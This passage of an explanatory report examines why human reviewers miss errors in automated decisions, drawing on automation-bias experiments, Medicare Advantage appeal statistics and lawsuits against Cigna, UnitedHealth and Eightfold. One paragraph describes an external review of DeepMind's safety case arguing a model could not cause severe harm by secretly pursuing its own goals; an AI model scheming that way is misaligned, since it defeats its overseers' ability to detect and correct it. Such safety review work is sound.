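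In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors' reviews were efficient because they could rely on coverage policies based on current research. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August removed another plaintiff and left two. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed twelve days later, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to apply to represent a wider class of patients. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

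### Why a second reviewer may add little

More time alone might not have helped Cigna's doctors find wrong denials. According to Cigna's account in the scheduling report, they looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. The software had already compared the procedure and the diagnosis with the policy. If the patient's history justified a test but the claim did not include that history, a doctor could study the claim for an hour and still agree with the software.

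The same problem affects a second human reviewer. If two clerks each recognise 60 percent of errors and their mistakes are independent, the second should find 60 percent of what the first missed, so together they find 84 of the 100 wrong refusals in the sample. But suppose 30 of the 100 are cases of mistaken identity, and neither clerk can find them because their screen doesn't show birth dates. The first clerk finds 60 of the other 70, and the second, equally skilled, finds about 9 of the remaining 10. Adding the second clerk doubles the hours but yields 9 more corrections instead of 24, and a third clerk could add at most one more.

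A second clerk can also raise or lower the number of false alarms, depending on how the company combines the two opinions. If either clerk can reverse a refusal and their mistakes are independent, they correct 84 errors but also reverse about 290 correct decisions, almost twice as many as one clerk. If both must agree, they correct only 36 errors but reverse only about 4 correct decisions. Unlike the other two arrangements, this reduces the total number of wrong decisions. The advantage shrinks if both clerks see the same misleading file, because they will then tend to raise the same false alarms.

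Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, one of the patients in ProPublica's report. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. That doctor may have read the file carefully, but van Terheyden could hardly have met this requirement, since documenting a deficiency takes a test. A doctor outside Cigna then read the medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. One case can't show how often an outside review corrects a refusal that an internal review upheld.

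A second reviewer who uses a different method can help even with less information than the first. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outsiders examined Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The argument relied on the assumption that a model would need great skill at hiding its actions. The outsiders did not have the company's underlying safety documents, but they looked for disasters that had required no such skill. One was a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, which sent unintended orders for 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Reviewing an argument about a whole system is very different from reviewing a decision about one telephone contract, but the telephone company would probably catch more cases like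 Weber's if its second clerk rang the applicant instead of rereading the file.

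## Why reviewers accept wrong AI outputs

The earlier calculations assumed that the telephone company's clerks recognise 60 percent of the wrong refusals they read. Researchers have measured such rates by giving professionals deliberately wrong advice and counting how often they reject it. In these experiments, most of which involve doctors, professionals follow much of the wrong advice, even in cases they would have got right alone, and also reject a good deal of correct advice.

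### A heart-sound classifier that stopped working

In the most recent experiment, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 2026). An AI system appeared to recommend an answer for each recording, but the researchers had set the recommendations by hand. They told the physicians that the system had been 96 percent accurate in earlier tests, but its recommendations were right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the sound on the screen also came from a different patient file than the sound, which gave the physicians another sign that something was wrong.

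The physicians classified 81 percent of the first ten recordings correctly and 58 percent of the last ten. Each recording had two possible answers, and the system's recommendations for the last ten were all wrong, so physicians could be right only by overriding it. The 58 percent is therefore in effect the rate at which they caught its errors, and random guessing would have given about 50 percent. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 physicians mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything about it had changed, 18 said so.

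Half of the physicians had to record their own classification before they saw the recommendation. The researchers expected this technique, a form of cognitive forcing, to help. It did not improve accuracy overall, and in the last block this group got 52 percent right, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the recommendation first. The group's first classifications were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so the physicians could still tell a normal heart from an abnormal one, but they changed correct answers when the system disagreed.

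The physicians' confidence in their first classifications fell sooner than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the system's advertised accuracy of 96 percent led physicians to doubt themselves first. A company that gives its reviewers a supplier's accuracy figure could produce the same effect, especially if the system later gets worse and nobody updates the figure.

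### When judging first does help

Six weeks before that trial appeared, Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, reported the opposite result for trainee teachers. Yan assigned 240 students at a Chinese university to three groups and gave them descriptions of classroom situations. For each situation, the students chose a teaching plan and a reason for it, and were correct only if both matched the answer agreed on by a panel of experts. Two of the groups received AI recommendations, half of them misleading. In one situation, a pupil rarely speaks in class but takes notes and completes the work. The misleading recommendation was to call on pupils at random, on the grounds that the pupil's silence showed a lack of engagement.

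| | Judged before seeing the advice | Saw the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer when the advice was right | 65% | 66% |
| Right answer when the advice was misleading | 54% | 37% |
| Copied the misleading advice completely | 26% | 47% |

Trainees who saw misleading advice before judging did worse than the third group, which had no AI. Those who judged first did about as well as the group without AI, so forming a view first protected them from most of the harm. Judging first did not noticeably reduce their willingness to accept good advice, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest reduction. The experts' answers were the most defensible ones for each description, which is a less definitive standard than a diagnosis.

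Judging first may have helped the trainees and not the physicians because their tasks differed. The description contained evidence against the misleading advice, so a trainee who had worked through it had reasons to doubt the recommendation. A physician who thought a heart sounded normal had only an impression to weigh against a system that was supposedly 96 percent accurate. A clerk who compares Anna Weber's birth date with the debtor's has evidence to check, like the trainee, while one who estimates whether a stranger will pay relies more on an impression, like the physician. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) also cites Buçinca and colleagues' earlier finding that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on AI, but that people preferred interfaces that demanded less effort.

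### Training and experience

A course on the weaknesses of AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent did. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

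The physicians who received the flawed set scored 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores on the other three cases by an average of about 28 points.

In some tasks, experienced reviewers are less likely to accept wrong AI outputs. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it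 was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found far less automation bias among more advanced trainees in breast imaging, but in a sample of only 20. In the heart-sound trial, experience made no difference. Even where experience helps most, a company would be unwise to rely on it, since very experienced radiologists still misrated more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions.

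### Hiring and lending advice that discriminates

The experiment closest to a company's decisions about people comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023 (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, twelve times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers in a timed task or decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had done well.

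About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" one that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed the plus or minus marks each applicant received for gender.

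The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory generic system as the fair one. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women, those who used the fair system favoured neither gender, and those who used the generic system favoured men. The generic system also led them to discriminate against Italian applicants, and the fair system did not reduce their nationality bias.

The professionals followed neither system closely. Even when the grades clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software, rather than automation bias. But weak influence can still change the overall result if it always pushes in the same direction. Suppose a company chooses between a man and an equally good woman 1,000 times, and would normally pick each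 about 500 times. If the system's advice changes 50 of those choices from the woman to the man, the company hires about 550 men and 450 women. Its professionals could still truthfully report that they often disagree with the software.

### Anchoring on the output

Anchoring means that people's judgements stay too close to the first answer they see. Darapaneni and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Green and Chen in which people anchored on an algorithm's risk score. For example, a clerk might estimate a 5 percent risk of non-payment from a file alone. If the clerk sees "30 percent risk of non-payment" before opening the file, they may adjust that figure only a little after reading it.

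Experiments that make people judge first partly test the anchoring explanation, because people cannot anchor on a recommendation they have not seen. When the trainee teachers judged first, most of the harm disappeared. The physicians had also formed a view of each heart sound first, but they still changed their answers to match the AI's, so anchoring alone cannot explain their behavior. They more likely deferred to the system because it had a good reputation.

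People may also defer to bad advice regardless of its source. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Inaccurate advice made doctors less accurate under either label. The telephone company's clerks might therefore be no more critical of a senior colleague who was wrong as often as the software.

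### Looking for less evidence

A person who has a recommendation may also stop looking for other evidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that can result. In an error of commission, people follow incorrect advice, as Weber's clerk did. In an error of omission, they miss a problem the system did not flag. For example, if an applicant sends a forged payslip and the telephone company's system accepts them without a warning, a clerk may never look at the payslip.

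Darapaneni and colleagues report that in research on flying by Skitka and colleagues (1999), people cross-checked less when automation was present. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites a similar study of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. In that study, incorrect marks made readers miss cancers they had been able to find without the software.

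People also become more likely to defer to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. This suggests that if Weber's clerk has to spend four minutes in another program to find a birth date, the clerk will be more inclined to trust the match, even when there is time to check it.

### Rare errors

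Errors are much rarer at the telephone company than in any of these experiments. The advice was wrong in 12 of 40 mammograms, half of the classroom situations, three of the six diagnoses for the physicians who received flawed advice, and between 10 and 100 percent of the heart sounds. At the company, 2 percent of refusals are wrong, so a clerk who reads 200 a day sees about four wrong ones.

Clerks are likely to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Schlicker and colleagues note that detecting malfunctions takes sustained vigilance, especially when a system has worked flawlessly until then. A clerk who has just read 49 correct refusals also has some reason to expect the fiftieth to be correct. If most of the clerk's past doubts turned out to be unfounded, as is likely when errors are rare, the clerk may reasonably learn to ignore them, including the one about Weber.

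None of the experiments described here compared rare errors with common ones, so they cannot show how much a reviewer's detection rate would fall if one output in 50 were wrong instead of one in two. The mammogram experiment began with ten correct suggestions, which probably raised the radiologists' trust, but it had no comparison group without them.

### Time pressure

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports earlier research showing that people are especially prone to skip independent checks when they have a lot to keep in mind (cognitive load). Reviewers with long queues usually work under such a load.

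Automation bias also occurs without time pressure. The physicians in the heart-sound trial accepted wrong advice even though they could replay each recording as often as they liked, and so did those in Pakistan, who had 75 minutes for six cases. With ten minutes instead of 90 seconds, the telephone company's clerks could look up a birth date, but if they see no reason to doubt the match, they may spend the extra time confirming it.

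### The personal cost of disagreeing

A reviewer who overrides a system may have to justify it to a manager, and will look foolish if the system was right. There is little evidence on how this affects reviewers. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants, who saw their role as representing their employer's view and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. If fairness and the company's interests conflicted, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

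Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common this attitude is, though it fits the worry about recruiters at Deutsche Telekom. The experiment itself could not measure the consequences of disagreeing, because nobody had to explain an override to a superior. If anything, participants had a financial reason to agree, since most would have earned significantly more by always following the system.

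### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers who rely on a system for long enough may lose the ability to do the task themselves, and with it the ability to notice the system's mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video.

*Augmentation or erosion* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause (Fortune, 2025). The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could also have contributed.

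A later trial did not find this loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 29.7 percent of examinations before they used AI and 30.0 percent after they stopped. Given the statistical uncertainty, these results are compatible with a fall of up to about four percentage points, but not with the six-point fall in the 2025 study. The two studies used different measures, and some of the less experienced Norwegian doctors performed only a few examinations in the last phase. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* also calls a study by Okumura and colleagues reassuring because it found that doctors learned from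 the software over time.

The evidence for lasting loss of skill is therefore mixed. These studies also measured how well doctors work alone, which is related to but different from the ability to reject wrong AI outputs. Companies may have a bigger problem with people who never acquire the skill. A clerk hired after the telephone company introduces the system may never have decided an application without it. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent research on office work in which fluent AI assistance gave people a strong sense of understanding while they learned the least.

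### Whether explanations help

In experiments, giving reviewers explanations of an AI's outputs has mostly not helped them catch more errors, although many companies and lawmakers hope it will. In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. People working with the AI were no more accurate with explanations than when they saw only its answer and confidence.

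*From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly protect the clinicians from this effect. In the hiring experiment, the plus and minus marks for gender were also explanations. Anyone who read them could see why the system favoured the man, but the professionals' choices still moved towards men. Practice may not help much either. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine found that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of using it.

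*Trusting the Tool*, however, finds that explanations do reduce over-reliance when they make checking the output easy compared with doing the task from scratch. For example, checking a path drawn through a maze is much quicker than finding one. The words "unpaid debts" on the screen of Weber's clerk don't help the clerk check the refusal, and they make it look better founded than it is. Showing the two birth dates would make the refusal easy to check.

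Reviewers can also benefit from a signal that a particular output is doubtful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI. They worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which were seriously wrong. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. The traffic light shows physicians which cases to check more closely, though it doesn't explain the diagnosis. It would be of little use for an error that all the models shared. Weber's refusal, for example, would get a green light if they all relied on the same faulty payment record.

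### Rejecting correct outputs

Reviewers also override systems that are right. While the heart-sound classifier was still 90 percent accurate, the physicians using it were right only 81 percent of the time. The trainee teachers did not give the correct answer in about a third of the cases where the AI had recommended it. The professionals in the hiring experiment passed over so many good recommendations that they earned no more with AI than without it.

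Part of the reason may be that people forgive errors less easily in machines than in humans. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites research by Madhavan and Wiegmann in which people penalised an automated adviser more heavily than a human one for the same error rate. Reviewers may also act on their own preferences. Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals overrode the fair system partly to choose the kind of applicant they liked. Such an override looks like independent judgement in a company's records.

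A company that tells its reviewers to be more sceptical may therefore get more overrides of both right and wrong outputs, and possibly more wrong decisions overall. A reviewer adds value by treating right and wrong outputs differently. Among Yan's trainees, those who saw the advice first followed it completely in 66 percent of cases when it was right and 47 percent when it was misleading, a gap of 19 percentage points. The gap was 39 points for those who made their own judgement first. They had become better at telling good advice from bad, which general scepticism would not have achieved.

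### When people and AI do better together

The usual baseline is the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, cited by critics of "humanwashing", which found that combining people and AI tended to improve performance only where people were better than the AI. The heart-sound trial complicates this pattern. The physicians were better than the classifier from the second block onwards, so combining the two might have been expected to help. Physicians with AI did outperform the classifier, but they did worse than physicians who classified the same sounds without it. The combination did not outperform both the classifier and the unaided physicians in any of the four blocks. A likely reason is that most physicians did not realise they had become better than the classifier. Even reviewers who are better than a system need to know when to rely on their own judgement.

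Newer research on language models has not yet established when combining human and AI judgement improves results. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 meta-analysis that found possible benefits for some tasks and substantial uncertainty overall. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning in one randomised study, although the model did well by itself. A later trial found a modest improvement. Other studies suggest larger gains when doctors receive training or work collaboratively with the AI, though training alone did not protect the physicians in Pakistan from wrong advice.

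AI improves the work of less experienced people more reliably than that of experienced people. In Pedersen and colleagues' trial, less experienced doctors found polyps in 39.5 percent of colonoscopies with AI, up from 31.9 percent without it, while experienced doctors did not improve. A doctor can easily check a mark on the video by moving the camera to look. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, junior doctors used a language model to classify deposits in the arteries of the neck. Their most common mistake fell from 88 cases to 21. But in 33 of 800 readings (4.1 percent), they were right without the model and wrong with it, mostly where the report's wording was ambiguous or the case was near the boundary between two categories.

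These results compare assisted doctors with unassisted ones, so they do not show that the doctors improved on the model. A company needs to know whether reviewers do so before it pays people to review an AI system's decisions. Review is most likely to help when the reviewer can contribute something the system lacks, such as what an applicant explains on the telephone.

### From the laboratory to the office

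Company reviewers may do better or worse than the participants in these experiments because they work under different conditions. The experimenters chose errors that would look plausible, and participants usually had no one to ask. The physicians heard only heart sounds and did not meet the patients, and the classifier got worse much faster than most real systems would. A clerk can sometimes look up a record or call the applicant, and may learn over the years which kinds of cases the software gets wrong.

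That kind of learning depends on feedback, which many reviewers lack. The professionals in the hiring experiment complained that they did not find out whether their decisions or the AI's had been correct. Daily work can also be monotonous, and Faas and colleagues warn that long periods of monitoring can detach experts from the work they are good at. Laboratory participants, by contrast, know that researchers are watching, work for a short time and have no quota to meet.

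The limited evidence from real workplaces is mixed. According to The Parliament Magazine, researchers found that child welfare experts corrected erroneous algorithmic advice. Robodebt staff, who were working to targets, let wrong debt notices through. Working conditions may explain more of this contrast than differences between the people involved.

The experiments support the conclusion that wrong advice makes professionals less accurate in very different tasks, and that neither a warning nor a training course reliably prevents this. But the telephone company cannot assume that its clerks will catch 58 percent of errors, because that figure depends on the task, how common errors are and what the reviewer can check.

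Neely (2026, *A human in the loop is not a control*) doubts that a credit officer or claims assessor who approves an AI agent's output fifty times a day would do better than the physicians in the heart-sound trial. Neely is a business adviser and offers no data, but the doubt is reasonable for judgements that rest on an impression, such as whether a stranger will keep paying for a telephone. It is too pessimistic for facts that a reviewer can check on the screen. A clerk who has both birth dates there can see that Weber is not the debtor without any particular confidence or experience.

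## Who asks for a correction, and what appeals reveal

Anna Weber knows she is not the debtor without comparing two birth dates on a screen, because she has always paid her bills. An appeal would let her tell somebody who can act on it. This is the main attraction of letting the affected person start a review. The law gives people a right to contest some automated decisions, but the company learns of its mistake only if the person completes a series of steps, and many people drop out.

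### Seven steps to a correction

Weber first has to learn that the company refused her. She gets a letter, but Deutsche Telekom doesn't tell employees when the AI proposed them for a project and nobody chose them. She also has to learn that AI was involved. She could complain without knowing this, but she would probably assume that somebody had already looked at her file, and she would not think to ask for a human review.

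Then she has to suspect an error. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that many failures of AI systems go unnoticed because they resemble ordinary operations, and a polite letter about insufficient creditworthiness can easily pass for one. If she does suspect an error, she has to be able to show it, know where to appeal and think the contract is worth the effort. Finally, her appeal has to reach a reviewer who can change the result and does so. Crick names three similar conditions: people need to know that AI was involved, understand enough to challenge its role, and have somewhere effective to take the challenge.

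In the earlier example, the telephone company wrongly refuses 2,000 people a year. The shares below are invented, and each is a share of the people left after the previous step.

| Step | Share who get past it | People left, of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Learns of the refusal | 95% | 1,900 |
| Learns that AI was involved | 60% | 1,140 |
| Suspects an error | 50% | 570 |
| Can show it | 60% | 342 |
| Knows where to appeal | 50% | 171 |
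| Finds it worth the effort | 50% | 86 |
| Reaches a reviewer who changes the result | 80% | 68 |

No step loses more than half of the people who reach it, yet only 3.4 percent of the wrongly refused applicants get a contract. If the letter named the debt and the creditor and explained how to reply, it could help people suspect the error, show it and know how to ask for a correction. Perhaps 90 percent would then get past each of these steps, and about 330 people would get their contracts, almost five times as many, without any change to the system or the reviewers.

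Surveys suggest that people drop out at these steps. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the American health policy research organisation KFF, cites a 2023 survey of people with health insurance. Only 40 percent believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51 percent were unsure. Of those who had had a problem with their insurance in the past year, one in ten had filed a formal appeal.

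### How many Americans appeal

American health insurers have to report how often patients appeal and win, so the data on appeals is unusually good. It covers decisions made by software, staff or both, but doesn't show how many involved AI.

The largest set concerns Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover more than half of the people in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. These plans require prior authorization for many treatments, meaning the insurer must agree before the patient receives them. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7 percent. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 percent of those they reconsidered.

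The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) looked more closely at skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay. Its report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, covers the decisions of 19 insurers in June 2024. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) compares these results with those for two more expensive kinds of care.

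| Decisions | Share of denials appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all prior authorization, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Admission to a skilled nursing facility, June 2024 | 18% | 95% |
| Admission to a rehabilitation hospital, June 2024 | 31% | 43% |
| Admission to a long-term care hospital, June 2024 | 36% | 36% |
| Marketplace plans, claims after treatment, 2024 | 0.3% | about 34% |

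The last row covers plans people buy for themselves on the federal website HealthCare.gov. Insurers there denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks, and patients appealed about 263,000 of them. When insurers upheld their denials, patients took only about 4 percent of those cases to an outside reviewer, KFF reports.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that in 2025 the largest insurers overturned 67 percent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47 percent in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, and 43 percent in marketplace plans. The 67 percent figure covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, so it does not necessarily mean that the rate has fallen since 2024. The new rules do not require insurers to publish how many appeals they received, so an insurer that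 reports overturning 0 percent may have rejected every appeal or received none.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

People who appeal a Medicare Advantage denial tend to be those who are sure of their case and have the documents to prove it. Four in five appeals succeed, but the share of all denials that are wrong may therefore be different.

In the telephone example, 86 wrongly refused applicants appeal and 68 of them win. Suppose 30 of the 98,000 correctly refused applicants also appeal, and all of them lose. The company then overturns 68 of 116 appeals, or 59 percent, although only 2 percent of its refusals are wrong.

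The true error rate could also be very high. Of every 1,000 Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, patients appealed 115, and insurers overturned 93 of those. Nobody reopened the other 885. If every appeal was decided correctly, the appeal figures alone are compatible with any error rate from 9.3 percent, if all 885 were right, to 97.8 percent, if all 885 were wrong.

A random sample can narrow this range. In an earlier study, HHS OIG sampled 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every case file, and physicians examined the medical records in some of them. From the results, HHS OIG estimated that 13 percent of all such denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. Insurers overturned more than 80 percent of the denials that patients appealed that year, so using the overturn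 rate as the error rate for all denials would have overstated it about sixfold.

Part of the gap may come from what the two figures count. KFF notes that a request may have lacked the necessary documents at first, in which case the denial was reasonable at the time and the appeal succeeded because of the new evidence. Insurers may also reverse denials for tactical reasons. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there damages the plan's official quality rating. KFF suggests that if few patients appeal, an insurer may prefer to reverse the denials they challenge rather than take that risk.

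According to KFF, HHS OIG has suggested that automatic outside review also encourages insurers to examine first appeals closely. This may help explain why Medicare Advantage plans overturn more denials than Medicaid and marketplace plans, which have no automatic review. A low overturn rate can therefore be a bad sign too, if the second reviewer is repeating the work of the first.

Neither motive fully explains why insurers overturned 95 percent of appealed denials for nursing facilities but only 36 percent for long-term care hospitals. Both kinds of denial are subject to the same outside review. Money may account for some of the difference, since an average stay cost traditional Medicare $16,000 in a nursing facility and $43,000 in a long-term care hospital, so insurers have more to lose by approving hospital stays. But when a company reverses nearly every decision it reconsiders, its first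 review is missing something, whether evidence, time or willingness to approve. HHS OIG concluded that some patients had initially been refused necessary care and that the high reversal rate raised concerns about the denials nobody had appealed. It asked Medicare's administrators to fix the problems in first reviews that were causing so many reversals.

The share of people who appeal is also a poor measure of errors. Patients appealed 19.9 percent of denials by CVS Health but 1.6 percent of those by Kaiser. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors may settle many disagreements before they become appeals, which would lower its appeal rate even if it made just as many mistakes.

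### The claims against UnitedHealth

Some of the best-known figures on AI errors come from a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer. Patients and their families sued in November 2023 over nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The tool predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others.

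*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes the lead case. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, allegedly because of the algorithm. The family paid for almost a year of further care until Lokken died.

The complaint alleges that patients who appealed such denials won about 90 percent of the time, but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. By those figures, about 20 of every 10,000 patients appealed and 18 won, so we can't tell from the appeals how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. Social media posts have nonetheless described the AI as having a "90 percent error rate". The plaintiffs' stronger point is that the company allegedly knew how few patients would appeal, and could therefore expect to keep the savings from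 wrong denials.

UnitedHealth replies that it does not use nH Predict to decide on coverage, so the case rests on a "faulty premise". The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) left that question for later. The court had dismissed several claims but allowed the patients to argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which stated that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it developed nH Predict, what it hoped to gain, and how its internal AI Review Board supervised the tool. The court did not require the company to disclose the source code or the data.

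The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is a reason to investigate the tool, but it does not show which denials were wrong. According to Potter, naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the predicted number of days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. If the court finds this to be true, it will be hard to argue that the prediction was only one piece of information among many.

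HHS OIG's figures show a similar pattern but don't settle the case. naviHealth handled half of the nursing facility requests that HHS OIG reviewed and denied 14 percent of those it handled. When its denials were appealed, 97 percent were overturned. Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* adds that UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 percent of its own appealed denials. But these were requests for admission, whereas Lokken's insurer stopped paying for care that had already begun. Patients in this group also appealed 18 percent of denials, compared with 0.2 percent in the complaint, so the two sets of numbers should not be combined.

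The case has not reached trial. In August, the patients opposed a new defence that they said UnitedHealth could have raised months earlier (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the patients have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a wider class of patients, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

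### A right to see and dispute the score

Job applicants usually drop out at an earlier step than patients, because a rejection email doesn't mention a score. In January 2026, applicants in California sued Eightfold, whose matching software Deutsche Telekom has been piloting. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) lists Microsoft, Chevron and Bayer among Eightfold's customers.

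The *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc. complaint* alleges that Eightfold collects data such as social media profiles and location, and builds profiles of people who may not know the company exists. It also alleges that these people have no meaningful opportunity to review or dispute the resulting report before it affects whether they get a job. According to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the software labels applicants "team player" or "introvert" before any human reads their applications.

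The applicants rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law written for agencies that compile reports on people for lenders and employers. An employer that wants to reject someone because of such a report must first give them a copy and a description of their rights. If the person disputes an entry, the agency normally has 30 days to investigate. If a similar rule had covered Weber's case, she would have seen the debts before the company decided.

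Eightfold denies that the law applies. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argues that it makes software employers use to analyse information from applicants for their own internal use, and that it is not a consumer reporting agency. The dispute is therefore partly about where the data come from. The applicants first sued in a state court, and the case is now before a federal court in northern California, where Eightfold asked the judge in April to dismiss it. In October, Mills's *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026) still described the case as a test of whether AI scores count as consumer reports.

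If the applicants win, people in their position would find it much easier to learn of a score, suspect an error and know whom to contact, but they might still struggle to prove the error. An applicant can document a degree that the software missed, but could hardly prove that they are not an introvert. A match score also depends on the employer's criteria and matters only relative to other candidates' scores, which the applicant would not see.

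The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, requires a platform that removes a user's post to give reasons, disclose whether it used automated means, and explain how to contest the removal. The user then has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform may not let software alone decide the complaint. Larger platforms must also publish how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed. They must separately report indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate, which is sensible because these cannot be worked out from complaints.

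### Cheap information or a shifted burden

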